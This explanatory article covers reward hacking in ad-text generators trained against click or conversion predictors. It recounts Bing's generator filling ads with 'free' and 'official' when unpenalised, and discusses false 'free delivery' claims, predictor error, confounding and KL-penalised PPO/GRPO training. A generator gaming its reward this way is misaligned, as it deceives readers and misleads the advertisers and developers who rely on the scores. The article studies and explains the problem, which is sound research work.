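# Reward hacking when a click or conversion predictor is the reward for generated text

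## Clicks, conversions and learned rewards

Online advertisers pay to show people short texts, hoping that some will click and then buy. Since about 2019, advertising companies have trained language models to write these texts. Training a model to win clicks requires a score for each text it tries, which usually comes from a second model that estimates how likely a reader is to click. Researchers call this score the reward, and they call it reward hacking when the trained model raises the reward in ways that don't serve the goal behind it. In advertising, the model can do this by writing texts that score well but get no clicks, or texts that get clicks by misleading readers.

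Wang, Gu and colleagues at Microsoft measured a case of reward hacking while building an ad writer for Bing, described in *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements* (2021). They first trained a language model to imitate about six million ads supplied by advertisers, then trained it further to raise the click rate predicted by a second model. Their full reward penalized phrases such as "free ship", "lowest price" or "official" if they did not appear in the advertiser's own material. When they trained without this penalty, the average predicted click rate rose to 0.357, compared with 0.290 for a model with no click training, and the share of ads that broke the phrase rules rose from 7% to 84%. When the model was also given the reader's search query, the share rose from 14% to 89%. Almost every ad contained words like "official" and "free".

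The rules compare the ad with the landing page, the web page that a click leads to, so an ad can break a rule and still be true. An ad promising free shipping would break a rule if the shop does ship free but doesn't say so on that page. The predicted click rates are far higher than real ones because the researchers discarded most of the unclicked examples from the data behind the predictions, so only comparisons between the rates are meaningful. The live test on Bing did not include the version that produced ads full of "official" and "free", so it is unknown whether real people would have clicked on them.

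### What advertisers count

An impression is one showing of a text to one person. The click-through rate, or CTR, is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions. Advertisers care about CTR because a reader must click before doing anything else, according to *CREATER* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which describes an ad-writing system at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. A conversion is the action the advertiser wants after the click, such as a purchase or a sign-up. CTCVR is the share of impressions that lead to both a click and a conversion. If 100,000 impressions bring 2,000 clicks and 100 purchases, the CTR is 2%, 5% of clicks lead to a purchase, and the CTCVR is 0.1%.

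The predictor is the learned model that estimates these rates from a text and its context. Wang and colleagues built theirs from about 207 million records of ads on Bing, each marked as clicked or not. They included the ad's position on the page as an input because ads near the top get more clicks whatever their wording. On records held out from training, the predictor ranked a clicked record above an unclicked one about 83% of the time. People wrote all the ads in those records, so the figure does not directly measure the predictor's accuracy on text from a language model.

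### Why a prediction stands in for the click

Real clicks are the better evidence, but they arrive slowly. A randomised A/B test needs about 81,000 impressions of each text to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a CTR of 2.0% and one of 2.2% at the usual 5% significance level. The live test on Bing compared three systems, ran for 8.8 days and gathered more than 3.5 million impressions for each.

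Training requires millions of scores. A single pass through the Bing training data means scoring at least one newly generated ad for each of six million examples. At 81,000 impressions per ad, that comes to nearly 500 billion impressions. Training can tolerate much noisier scores than a careful A/B test, so it would need fewer impressions than that, but users would still have to see every trial ad, including the bad early ones. Wang and colleagues feared that users would abandon the search engine before the model learned to write good ads. A predictor avoids this problem because it learns once from past clicks and can then score any number of new texts without showing them to anyone.

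The language model that writes the text is the generator, called the policy in reinforcement learning (machine learning that trains by reward). The generator receives a landing page and samples an ad. The predictor scores the ad, and the training procedure compares this score with that of a baseline ad for the same page. The procedure then makes the new ad's words more probable if it scored higher than the baseline and less probable if it scored lower. Over millions of ads, this shifts the generator towards whatever the predictor scores highly.

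What the company wants is a high actual CTR. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) states the target as the average CTR of the generated texts minus the CTR of the text a person wrote for the same product. While training against a predictor, however, the company has only the predicted rate. Write $\text{ctr}(x,y)$ for the actual rate of text $y$ in context $x$, and $\hat{c}(x,y)$ for the predicted one. Averaged over the texts that the generator produces,

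$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{c}(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}[\text{ctr}(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[\hat{c}(x,y) - \text{ctr}(x,y)].$$

Training raises the predicted click rate. It can do so by raising the actual click rate or by moving towards texts whose click rate the predictor overestimates, and the reward looks the same in both cases.

It therefore matters how far training has carried the generator from where it began. The starting point, the generator as it was before any training against the predictor, is the reference model. The standard measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With $\pi$ for the trained generator and $\pi_0$ for the reference model, it is

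$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right],$$

in units called nats. Take a reference model that promises free delivery in 1 ad out of 100, and suppose that training raises this to 90 out of 100 and changes nothing else about the ads. The divergence is then $0.9 \ln(0.90/0.01) + 0.1 \ln(0.10/0.99)$, or about 3.8 nats. An unchanged generator has a divergence of zero. A large value is no proof of trouble, but it does mean that the generator now mostly writes texts that used to be rare, and the predictor may have had few of those to learn from.

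### The shoe shop

The running example is a fictional shoe shop whose plain ad reads "Leather walking shoes, made to last." A generator trained on predicted clicks produces "Leather walking shoes, free delivery." The shop charges for delivery, so the second text is false. The predictor gives the plain text a CTR of 2% and the false one 3%. The table shows the plain text's results over 100,000 impressions, then three possible results for the false text.

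| Text and readers' response | Predicted CTR | Actual CTR | Clicks | Purchases | CTCVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2,000 | 100 | 0.100% |
| False text; readers ignore the promise | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2,000 | 100 | 0.100% |
| False text; readers click, then leave when they see the charge | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3,000 | 75 | 0.075% |
| False text; readers click, and many overlook the charge | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3,000 | 150 | 0.150% |

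If readers ignore the promise, the problem is predictor error, the difference between the predicted and actual rates, which here is one percentage point. The predictor's training data could easily cause this error. Perhaps past ads that mentioned free delivery came mostly from large, well-known shops, and the predictor attributes to the phrase clicks that were due to the shops' names.

If readers believe the promise, the prediction is exactly right but the ad is still bad. This is metric mismatch, a real rise in clicks or conversions that does not serve the reader, the advertiser or the platform. If readers leave when they see the charge, a shop that pays per click pays for 1,000 extra clicks and loses 25 sales. If they overlook the charge, the shop has deceived them and sells more shoes, at least until the complaints come in.

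The two cases need different remedies. Better data on free-delivery ads would correct the predictor if readers ignore the promise, but if they believe it, even a perfect click predictor would favour the false text. Rewarding CTCVR instead of CTR would favour the plain text if buyers abandon the purchase over the charge (0.100% against 0.075%), but would favour the false text even more strongly if they overlook the charge.

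Wang and colleagues anticipated both failures when they designed their reward. They warned that the generator might find strange texts, such as strings of attractive fragments, that the predictor scores unreasonably high, and that it might also write well-formed ads that falsely offer free shipping. The 84% of ads that broke the phrase rules could be examples of either failure or both, and only a live test could have shown which.

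### From a research model to a default setting

Early ad-writing systems filled in templates, such as "Purchase Your Dream" followed by a keyword. In their survey, *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang (2023) credit Hughes, Chang and Zhang (2019) with pioneering the use of reinforcement learning for the task. Hughes and colleagues trained a neural network to turn a landing page into a search ad, using a CTR prediction model as the reward. Wang and colleagues report that more than 15% of the resulting ads were labeled nonsense, broken or bad. Human judges also assessed the ads, but Hughes and colleagues ran no live experiment, so it remained unclear whether the ads would attract real users.

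Two years later Wang and colleagues started from a much stronger language model and added two terms to the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{click}} + \lambda_h R_{\text{human}} + \lambda_c R_{\text{cons}}.$$

The first term is the predicted click rate. The second gives credit for each word that matches the advertiser's own ad for the same page, which keeps the output close to the kind of text the predictor learned from and favours ordinary, fluent writing. The third is the phrase penalty, with a weight of 3 for concrete claims like "free ship" and 1 for vaguer words like "official". To choose the phrases, the researchers listed the frequent words and word pairs that contributed most to the predicted click rate and reviewed the top of the list by hand, in effect selecting the phrases a generator would be most likely to overuse.

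With all three terms in place, the share of ads that broke the rules fell to 0.5%, and the predicted click rate was 0.312. That is still above the 0.290 of the model without click training, but about two thirds of the gain from unpenalised training disappeared, because much of the apparent improvement in the ads had come from a short list of phrases.

Trained judges then rated 1,000 ads from each system. They accepted 92.9% of the new ads as good on every criterion, compared with 90.9% for the model without click training. They still faulted about 5% of the new ads for inaccurate information, so a list of forbidden phrases does not catch every false claim. In the live test, adding the new ads to Bing's pool of candidates raised clicks per page of search results by 1.3% and revenue by 1.7%, both statistically significant. The gains are modest but come from real users, and Microsoft put the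 system into production. They also reflect Bing's selection process, which picked the candidate with the highest predicted click probability for each landing page. Sampling several texts and keeping the one that the predictor scores highest is called best-of-N. It favors texts that the predictor overrates, even without further training of the generator.

Later work does not always use real clicks. *DeepGen* (2022), which describes another system for generating search ads, cites two earlier methods. One raised observed CTR by up to 7.01%. The other's 5.82% gain was in *estimated* CTR, so it is not evidence about readers. Wei and colleagues at Alibaba used a predicted-click reward like that of Hughes as a baseline, and trained their own generator directly on pairs of texts that advertisers had already compared in live A/B tests. Meta went back to a learned reward for its AdLlama model, using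 about 7 million pairs of ads, according to *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Ad platforms now commonly offer automatic ad text. Google's text customisation feature writes ad text from the advertiser's web pages and refreshes it at least every 48 hours. According to *Explaining AI marketing* (Rijo, 2026), Google runs the machine-written version only when it predicts that this version will do better than the advertiser's own. OpenAI, which sells ads inside ChatGPT, went further on 30 October 2026 by turning on "creative enhancements" without asking, for new and existing self-serve campaigns whose owners had not opted out. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Enabling Creative Enhancements* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces the email in which OpenAI told advertisers that it may write new headlines and descriptions to suit the conversation or the user's interests, and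 that the resulting ads can run without the advertiser reviewing each version. OpenAI can prepare the variations in advance or create them during the conversation.

The email lists better performance as one of the aims but doesn't explain how the system picks a wording, so it is not evidence that OpenAI trains a generator against a click predictor. OpenAI certainly uses some form of prediction elsewhere in the product. AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reported in August that advertisers who pay per click can have their ads steered towards clicks that are more likely to lead to a conversion.

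OpenAI tells advertisers in its help page *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* that it may reject misleading ads, and it describes the enhancements as adaptations of the advertiser's existing ad and landing page. Wang and colleagues checked their phrases against much the same material, but the email mentions no comparable check. OpenAI's terms for its creative tools, as quoted in Digiday's *OpenAI moves to automate ad creative*, make the advertiser responsible for reviewing what the tools produce. A shoe shop that leaves the default setting on would have to review the ad after some of its customers had read it.

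## How click and conversion predictors are trained and how accurate they are

A platform trains a click predictor on its log of past impressions, which records each text, whether the reader clicked, and context such as the search query, the picture and what the platform knows about the reader. A model, often a language model with a small output layer, turns each text and its context into a number. Training adjusts the model to minimise a loss, which measures how far its numbers are from what readers did. Several losses are in use, and the choice affects how well the predictor distinguishes between wordings.

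### From clicks to a loss

Suppose the shoe shop has shown its plain text 2,000 times and received 40 clicks, and has shown the free-delivery text 2,000 times and received 60. Pointwise regression takes each text by itself and trains the model to output the observed click rate, 2% for the plain text and 3% for the other. With $k_i$ clicks in $n_i$ impressions of text $y_i$ in context $x_i$, the loss over $M$ texts is

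$$L_{\text{point}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\hat{c}(x_i,y_i)-\frac{k_i}{n_i}\right)^2.$$

In this form, a text with 200 impressions counts as much as one with 200,000. A bigger drawback is that click rates also differ between products, audiences and positions on the page. A model can reduce its loss substantially by learning those differences while learning little about the effect of wording. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* reports that a pointwise predictor was worse than a pairwise one at ordering similar ad texts, which a generator's reward must do. The 83% that Wang and colleagues measured on Bing may not show how well a predictor does this either, because it compares records from different searches and advertisers, whereas a generator has to choose between wordings for a single page.

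A pairwise predictor learns only from comparisons. Meta's advertisers had often tried several texts with the same image, title and targeting, and each pair of such texts became a training example with the higher-CTR text as the winner. The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a score $s$ and makes the probability that one text beats another depend only on the difference between their scores. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$,

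$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\ln \sigma\big(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 0.31 if the winner's score is higher by 1. Any boost that the shared picture or product gives to both scores cancels out. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss either, so the output of a pairwise predictor is no longer an estimate of the CTR. The margin of victory is also lost, because 60 clicks against 40 makes the same training example as 41 against 40.

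The binomial likelihood keeps the counts. It treats each impression as an independent chance of a click, and training minimises

$$L_{\text{bin}} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Big[k_{ij}\ln r_{ij}+(n_{ij}-k_{ij})\ln(1-r_{ij})\Big], \qquad r_{ij}=\sigma(a_i+s_{ij}),$$

where $j$ runs over the texts in test $i$. All the texts in a test share the term $a_i$, which absorbs the appeal of the product or article, so a headline gets no credit for the story underneath it. For the shoe shop the best fit is a score gap of 0.42, the difference between the log-odds of 3% and of 2%. Had the counts been 6 and 4 clicks in 200 impressions each, the best gap would be the same, but the test would carry a tenth of the weight. If every impression is its own record and the shared term is absent, the formula reduces to cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks.

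### Rare and late conversions

A conversion predictor has far fewer positive examples than a click predictor. *An Analysis Of Entire Space Multi-Task Models For Post-Click Conversion Prediction* (2021), a paper on Twitter ads, notes that clicks can make up less than 1% of impressions, and only clicked impressions show whether a click leads to a purchase. For *Entire Space Multi-Task Model* (2018), Ma, Zhao and colleagues collected 8.95 billion impressions of recommended products on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. These led to 324 million clicks and 1.8 million purchases, or about one purchase per 5,000 impressions.

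The obvious approach is to train on the clicked impressions and predict which of them end in a purchase. But the platform then uses the model to score all impressions, including those of people who rarely click, and the model has seen few people like that. Ma and colleagues got around this with a factorisation:

$$\underbrace{P(\text{click and conversion}\mid x)}_{\text{CTCVR}} = \underbrace{P(\text{click}\mid x)}_{\text{CTR}} \times \underbrace{P(\text{conversion}\mid \text{click},x)}_{\text{conversion rate after a click}}.$$

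Here $x$ covers everything known about the impression, including the item on show. One network estimates the CTR, $\hat{c}$, and another the conversion rate after a click, $\hat{q}$. The two share the layer that represents users and products, so the conversion network benefits from the much larger number of click records. With $u_i=1$ for a click, $z_i=1$ for a conversion and $\ell$ for cross-entropy, the loss is

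$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(u_i,\hat{c}_i)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(u_i z_i,\ \hat{c}_i\hat{q}_i).$$

Both sums run over all $N$ impressions, which is why this is called an entire-space model. No term compares $\hat{q}$ with purchases directly, so the conversion network learns only through the product. Dividing a separate estimate of CTCVR by one of CTR gives an unstable conversion rate that can exceed 1, because click rates are so small.

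On a public sample of the Taobao data, the method raised the probability of ranking an impression that led to a purchase above one that did not from 62.1% to 65.3%. That was a large gain by the standards of the field, though 65% is still not far above the 50% expected from random ranking. The design remains in use. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an ad-writing system at the Chinese search company Baidu whose reward includes a CTCVR predicted in this way. A small language model first turns the query, the ad's details and its text into vectors.

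The factorisation is exact, but the estimates from it can still be biased. *Entire Space Counterfactual Learning for Reliable Content Recommendations* (2022) argues that the entire-space model remains open to selection bias, because conversion labels exist only for people who clicked. Changing the text makes this worse because it can change who clicks. The free-delivery ad may attract readers who hate paying for delivery, and the behaviour of people who clicked on the plain ad is a poor guide to what these readers will do at the checkout.

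Purchases can also come days after the click. Someone who clicks on Monday may buy on Friday, and a training set compiled on Wednesday will record that click as not leading to a purchase. Ma and colleagues did not address this problem because the delays in their system were tolerable. For a text generator, the delay is most harmful when it differs between wordings. Suppose two texts get the same number of clicks and each eventually leads to 100 purchases, but a text with "today only" gets 90 of them before Wednesday and the other gets 60. A predictor trained on Wednesday's data would rate the "today only" text 50% higher, even though both texts sell equally well.

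In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Meta's researchers used click-through rate (CTR) as a proxy for conversion rate, their true goal. Conversions are so sparse that the conversion rate was too noisy to train on.

### What else moves the clicks

A log records which texts got clicks, but not whether the wording caused them. The cause may be a confounder, a factor that influences both the wording and the clicks. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) gives the example of titles for holiday homes on Airbnb. Listings with "affordable" in the title may get more bookings because they are cheap. A model trained on these records could learn that the word itself brings bookings and put it in the title of a luxury riverside house. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) makes the general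 point in its title.

Loghmani then tested whether a confounder can change what a model writes. On Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about university life, answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays. The likely reason is that more people visit the site early in the week, since question scores and page views follow the same pattern. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a small language model in two steps. After the first step, in which the model learned to imitate the answers, 13.7% of the answers it generated contained "Happy", close to the one in seven expected if answers were spread evenly across the week. The second step used direct preference optimisation, which trains a generator on pairs of better and worse texts without a separate predictor, and the share rose to 21.2%. The share with "Monday"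 rose less, from 9.1% to 11.8%, but both increases were statistically significant.

The bias behind this was too small for anyone to notice by reading through the training pairs. Among the pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer won 958 times and lost 887, a win rate of 52%.

In advertising, the delivery algorithm is itself a confounder because it decides who sees which ad. Suppose half of the shoe shop's audience clicks on 4% of ads and the other half on 1%, whatever the wording. If the platform shows the plain text equally to both halves, its CTR is 2.5%. If it shows the free-delivery text to the frequent clickers 80% of the time, that text's CTR is 3.4%. The free-delivery text's CTR in the log is then more than a third higher only because of who saw it.

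An A/B test on the platform doesn't necessarily separate the effect of an ad from the effect of targeting. Braun and Schwartz (2024) documented an online experiment in which the platform delivered different ads to different mixes of users, so the comparison confused the two effects. They call this divergent delivery, and it could also affect AdLlama's training pairs. The ads in each pair had the same targeting criteria, but the criteria only determine who may see an ad, and the delivery system can still send the two texts to different people within that group. It is unclear how much this distorts the comparison. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, conclude from large datasets that advertisers can reduce the problem enough to compare ad content meaningfully. Some of these researchers work at Meta.

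If the confounder is known and recorded, one can try to subtract it. Loghmani simulated this with sports headlines, scoring each one by its positive sentiment plus a bonus for the popularity of the team it named, which was highest for teams from the East Coast of the United States. The bonus represented fans' interest in the team, not the quality of the headline. A generator trained on the combined score named East Coast teams in about 1,190 of 3,000 headlines, compared with 696 before training. Its average sentiment reached 0.73, compared with 0.88 for a generator rewarded for sentiment plus some random noise, without the bonus. When Loghmani estimated the bonus and subtracted it from the scores before training, average sentiment rose to 0.84 and East Coast teams appeared in about 530 headlines.

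The correction made more difference in a harder version, where sad news drew bigger audiences. Training on the raw scores left sentiment at 0.49, barely above the untrained model's 0.45, while training on the corrected scores raised it to 0.85. But Loghmani knew what the confounder was because he had created it. In a real log, someone would have to identify it first, and very few people would think to check the day of the week.

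### Randomised tests, and the noise that remains

Randomly choosing which readers see each text removes confounders, including ones nobody has thought of. Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra (2024) trained language models on A/B test results to write email subject lines. Loghmani reports that these subject lines had a higher click-through rate than ones written by people.

To measure how much randomisation helps, Loghmani used the Upworthy Research Archive, which Matias and colleagues published in 2021. Upworthy, an American site known for emotional headlines, tested several headlines for most of its stories on randomly assigned readers between 2013 and 2015. The archive records impressions and clicks for about 150,000 combinations of headline and image in 32,487 tests. Loghmani trained one predictor on pairs of headlines from the same test and another on an imitation of an ordinary log, made by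 keeping only one headline from each test. On new pairs, the first reached an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.82 and the second 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

The gap of 0.08 overstates the effect of confounding alone, because the imitation log also contained only about 26% of the headlines and its predictor used pointwise regression instead of a pairwise loss. Reaching 0.74 is arguably impressive for a predictor trained on a log with no comparisons.

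Loghmani tuned the log-trained predictor's regularisation, a penalty that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. A penalty of 18,000 gave the lowest error on held-out log records, but a penalty of 50,000 ranked randomised pairs best. Click rates on Upworthy rose and fell from month to month, and the held-out records contained the same swings as the training records, so a model that had learned the swings looked better on them than it was. A company that checks its predictor only against its own log can make the same mistake without noticing.

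Randomisation does not remove chance variation in click counts. If two texts with true CTRs of 3.0% and 3.2% are each shown to 2,000 people, they will get about 60 and 64 clicks on average, but the difference between the counts has a standard deviation of about 11. The better text therefore shows the higher observed rate only about 64% of the time, with ties split evenly. Raising this to 90% would take about 25,000 impressions per text.

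Conversions are a worse guide to which text is better. In the case where the shoe shop's customers leave on seeing the delivery charge, the plain text has a CTCVR of 0.100% and the false one 0.075%. Although that difference is large, 2,000 impressions of each text bring an average of only 2 purchases for the plain text and 1.5 for the false one. The plain text gets more purchases than the false one 49% of the time, the same number 22% of the time and fewer 29% of the time.

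A predictor can still learn from labels like these, because errors in individual pairs tend to average out over thousands of them. But noise affects the losses differently. If the better text wins 64% of the time, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a score gap of about 0.6. If each text had 20,000 impressions, the better one would win about 88% of the time, and the loss would be lowest at a gap of about 2.0, even though the texts are the same. The binomial loss is lowest near the true difference in log-odds, 0.07, in both cases. A pairwise reward can therefore make an improvement look bigger just because it was measured in larger tests.

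Noise also limits a predictor's measured accuracy. A predictor that always picked the truly better of the two texts would still agree with the observed result only 64% of the time.

### How well clicks can be predicted from headlines

The most detailed measurements so far come from *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026). Jung and An trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on Upworthy tests from before October 2014, using several losses, and tested it on later headlines. For comparison, they asked models they had not trained, including Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to pick the winning headlines. They excluded the months in which Upworthy's randomisation was faulty.

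Pair accuracy is the share of 2,892 headline pairs in which the predictor ranks the headline with the higher click rate above the other. The second measure is how often the predictor's top-ranked headline had the most clicks per impression, across 4,407 complete sets of about four headlines for the same story.

| Predictor | Pair accuracy | Picks the winner of a whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25.1% |
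| Qwen3-8B, asked without training | 53.7% | not reported |
| Simple classifier on words and word pairs | 69.4% | 33.7% |
| Opus 5.5, asked without training | 72.1% | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B, regression on click rates | 82.7% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to pick the winner of a pair | 85.5% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on each headline's share of clicks | 86.5% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, binomial likelihood | 87.4% | 47.0% |

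Training on clicks matters much more than the choice of loss. Jung and An had planned to show that the binomial likelihood beats training on click shares, but the difference of 0.9 points could be due to chance. Regression on click rates did clearly worse, as did a Bradley–Terry loss, which lowered pair accuracy by 1.9 points when it replaced the binomial likelihood in the same model. Even a model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2% after training on clicks, well above Opus 5.5. Opus reached only 73.7% on a subset of 600 pairs, even when it reasoned at length and voted five times on each pair.

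One reason for the gap is that language models' preferences among headlines differ from readers'. In one test pair about Batman, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." got a CTR of 1.20%, and "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" got 0.27%. Both Opus and the untrained Qwen model chose the second. Across the test pairs, headlines with a question mark tend to lose to those without one, yet the untrained Qwen model prefers headlines with question marks. Opus prefers headlines without them, but less than half as strongly as readers did. After training on clicks, the Qwen model's preference was close to the readers'. Using the untrained 8-billion-parameter model as the reward would therefore encourage a generator to write question headlines, which tend to get fewer clicks.

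An accuracy of 87% is not comparable with the figure for AdLlama's predictor, which picked the better of two ad texts in about 57% of pairs. From each Upworthy test, Jung and An took only the pair with the clearest difference in clicks, and only if that difference was statistically significant. A third of the test experiments had no such pair and were left out. Loghmani's pairs also had to differ significantly. Such pairs are easy for a predictor because the wording made a large difference, and their labels are seldom wrong. Even among these pairs, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 87.1% on the third with the widest gaps to 79.8% on the third with the narrowest.

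A predictor used to reward a generator must also score texts that differ only slightly. If many of the Facebook ad pairs had click rates as close as 3.0% and 3.2%, with a few thousand impressions per ad, even a perfect predictor would pick the observed winner only 60% to 70% of the time, and 57% would be a respectable result. If the labels came from much larger tests, 57% would be poor. The 47% for picking the winner of a whole set is a better guide to everyday use, because Jung and An did not select those sets for clear differences. It is nearly twice the rate of guessing, and some of the misses will be cases where the observed winner was just lucky. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) had described fine-tuned models as only marginally better than random at this task, although Jung and An cite a figure of 46.9% from a later version of that work.

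Predictions from text also work much better for some kinds of behaviour than for others. Jung and An trained the same 8-billion-parameter model to predict from captions which of two short videos a viewer would watch for longer. It was right 56.2% of the time, close to guessing. For likes on short videos, it reached 71.8% from titles and categories, but a simple model using only video length reached 68.6%. On a news site, the model picked the article a reader clicked 28.9% of the time from titles alone, compared with 21.8% for guessing. Adding the reader's last ten clicks raised this to 38.2%, so a predictor without information about the reader misses a good part of what decides a click on news.

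### Text unlike the records

Jung and An also tested the predictor on kinds of headlines it had never seen. They removed every training pair that contained a question mark, retrained the predictor and tested it on pairs with question marks. They did the same for digits, quotations and the first person. The regression version of the click-trained Qwen model did not do measurably worse in any of the four cases. It lost 4.1 points when they trained it only on headlines from before 25 June 2013 and tested it on headlines from 2015, though most of that loss may come from having less training data.

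The result is reassuring but limited, because people at Upworthy wrote all of those headlines to get clicks, including the ones in unseen formats. A generator in training doesn't share those writers' habits, so its headlines can move further from the recorded data. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, for example, ordinary fine-tuning on A/B test results raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. The headlines also became more hyperbolic and used a narrower vocabulary.

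Held-out accuracy barely changes when a predictor misjudges a rare word, even if the generator later uses that word often. Suppose that 0.7% of the held-out comparisons involve a particular word and the predictor gets every one of them wrong. These errors lower its accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a predictor at 87% would still look excellent. If the generator then puts the word into 43.7% of its headlines, the same fault distorts the reward for all of those headlines.

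## How a language model is trained to raise predicted clicks

In each round of training, the generator writes texts, the predictor scores them, and the generator is updated to make the high-scoring texts more probable. Most procedures also subtract a penalty that grows as the generator moves away from the reference model. The predictor usually stays fixed, so it scores the generator's changing texts using only what it learned about readers before this training began.

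### The objective and its optimum

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $r$ is the predictor's score, and $\beta$ is the penalty for each nat of distance from the reference model. The penalty is meant to keep the generator close to the kind of text that the predictor can score accurately, and to stop it from producing only a few high-scoring texts.

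In practice the training procedure takes the penalty off each text's score, leaving an adjusted reward of $r-\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a text that has become 60 times as probable as it was at the start loses $0.1\times\ln 60$, or 0.41. Training moves probability from texts with a low adjusted reward to texts with a high one, and an ideal procedure would stop when all texts had the same adjusted reward. Solving for that point gives the optimum:

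$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Each text's original probability is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The exponential makes the generator very sensitive to predictor error. With $\beta=0.1$, an error of +0.5 multiplies a text's odds by $e^5$, or about 148. Suppose the shoe shop's reference model promises free delivery in 1 ad out of 100. Suppose also that the promise doesn't affect clicks, but the predictor scores ads that make it 0.5 too high. The odds of 1 to 99 become 148 to 99, so about 60% of the ads now make the promise. The table shows the same calculation for other values of $\beta$.

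| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Ads that promise free delivery | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 11% | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.6 |

A real advantage of 0.5 would have the same effect. The penalty limits good and bad changes alike, because it depends only on how far the probabilities have moved.

The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. If the reward is the click rate itself, the gap between 2% and 3% is 0.01, and $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds by only 1.1. If the reward is in log-odds, the same gap is 0.42 and the odds rise more than 60-fold. This is a particular problem for pairwise predictors, because their scale depends on the size of the tests they were trained on. The gap between the same two texts was about 0.6 after small tests and about 2.0 after larger ones. At $\beta=0.1$, those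 gaps multiply the odds by about 400 and about 485 million. A company that retrains its predictor on larger tests and keeps the old $\beta$ could get a very different generator.

The predictor's errors affect what the generator writes only if they differ between wordings for the same product. If the predictor overrates every ad for the shoe shop by the same amount, the excess cancels in $Z(x)$ and the optimum doesn't change.

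### PPO and GRPO

Nobody can compute the optimum directly for a real generator, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. Reinforcement learning approaches it through samples. The basic update changes the generator's weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where the advantage $A$ is the text's reward minus a baseline. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), subtracting a baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged but makes it less noisy.

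Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, gets its baseline from a value network, a further copy of the language model that forecasts the final reward after each token (a word or part of a word). If the forecast for the shoe ad is 0.2 before the word "free" and 0.6 after it, that word gets most of the credit. PPO also limits how much the generator can learn from one batch of samples. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the current generator divided by its probability when the batch was sampled. PPO maximises

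$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once it is 20% more probable than it was at sampling. Each new batch resets the comparison, so the total change can still be large. A phrase whose probability rose by a fifth per batch would go from 1% of ads to 60% in 23 batches. Only the KL penalty discourages the generator from moving far from its starting point.

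*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which needs no value network. The generator writes a group of texts for the same prompt, and each text's advantage is its score relative to the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average score and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of its scores.

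GRPO gives every token in a text the same advantage, so it cannot isolate the effect of the word "free" within one ad. That effect shows up only across many ads, some with the word and some without. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 answers per question and set $\beta$ to 0.04.

Four shoe ads with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 have advantages of −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and +1.70. If the scores were 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.010, the advantages would be the same. GRPO therefore updates the model just as strongly on a product whose ads have almost identical predicted scores, where the small differences may be mostly error. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

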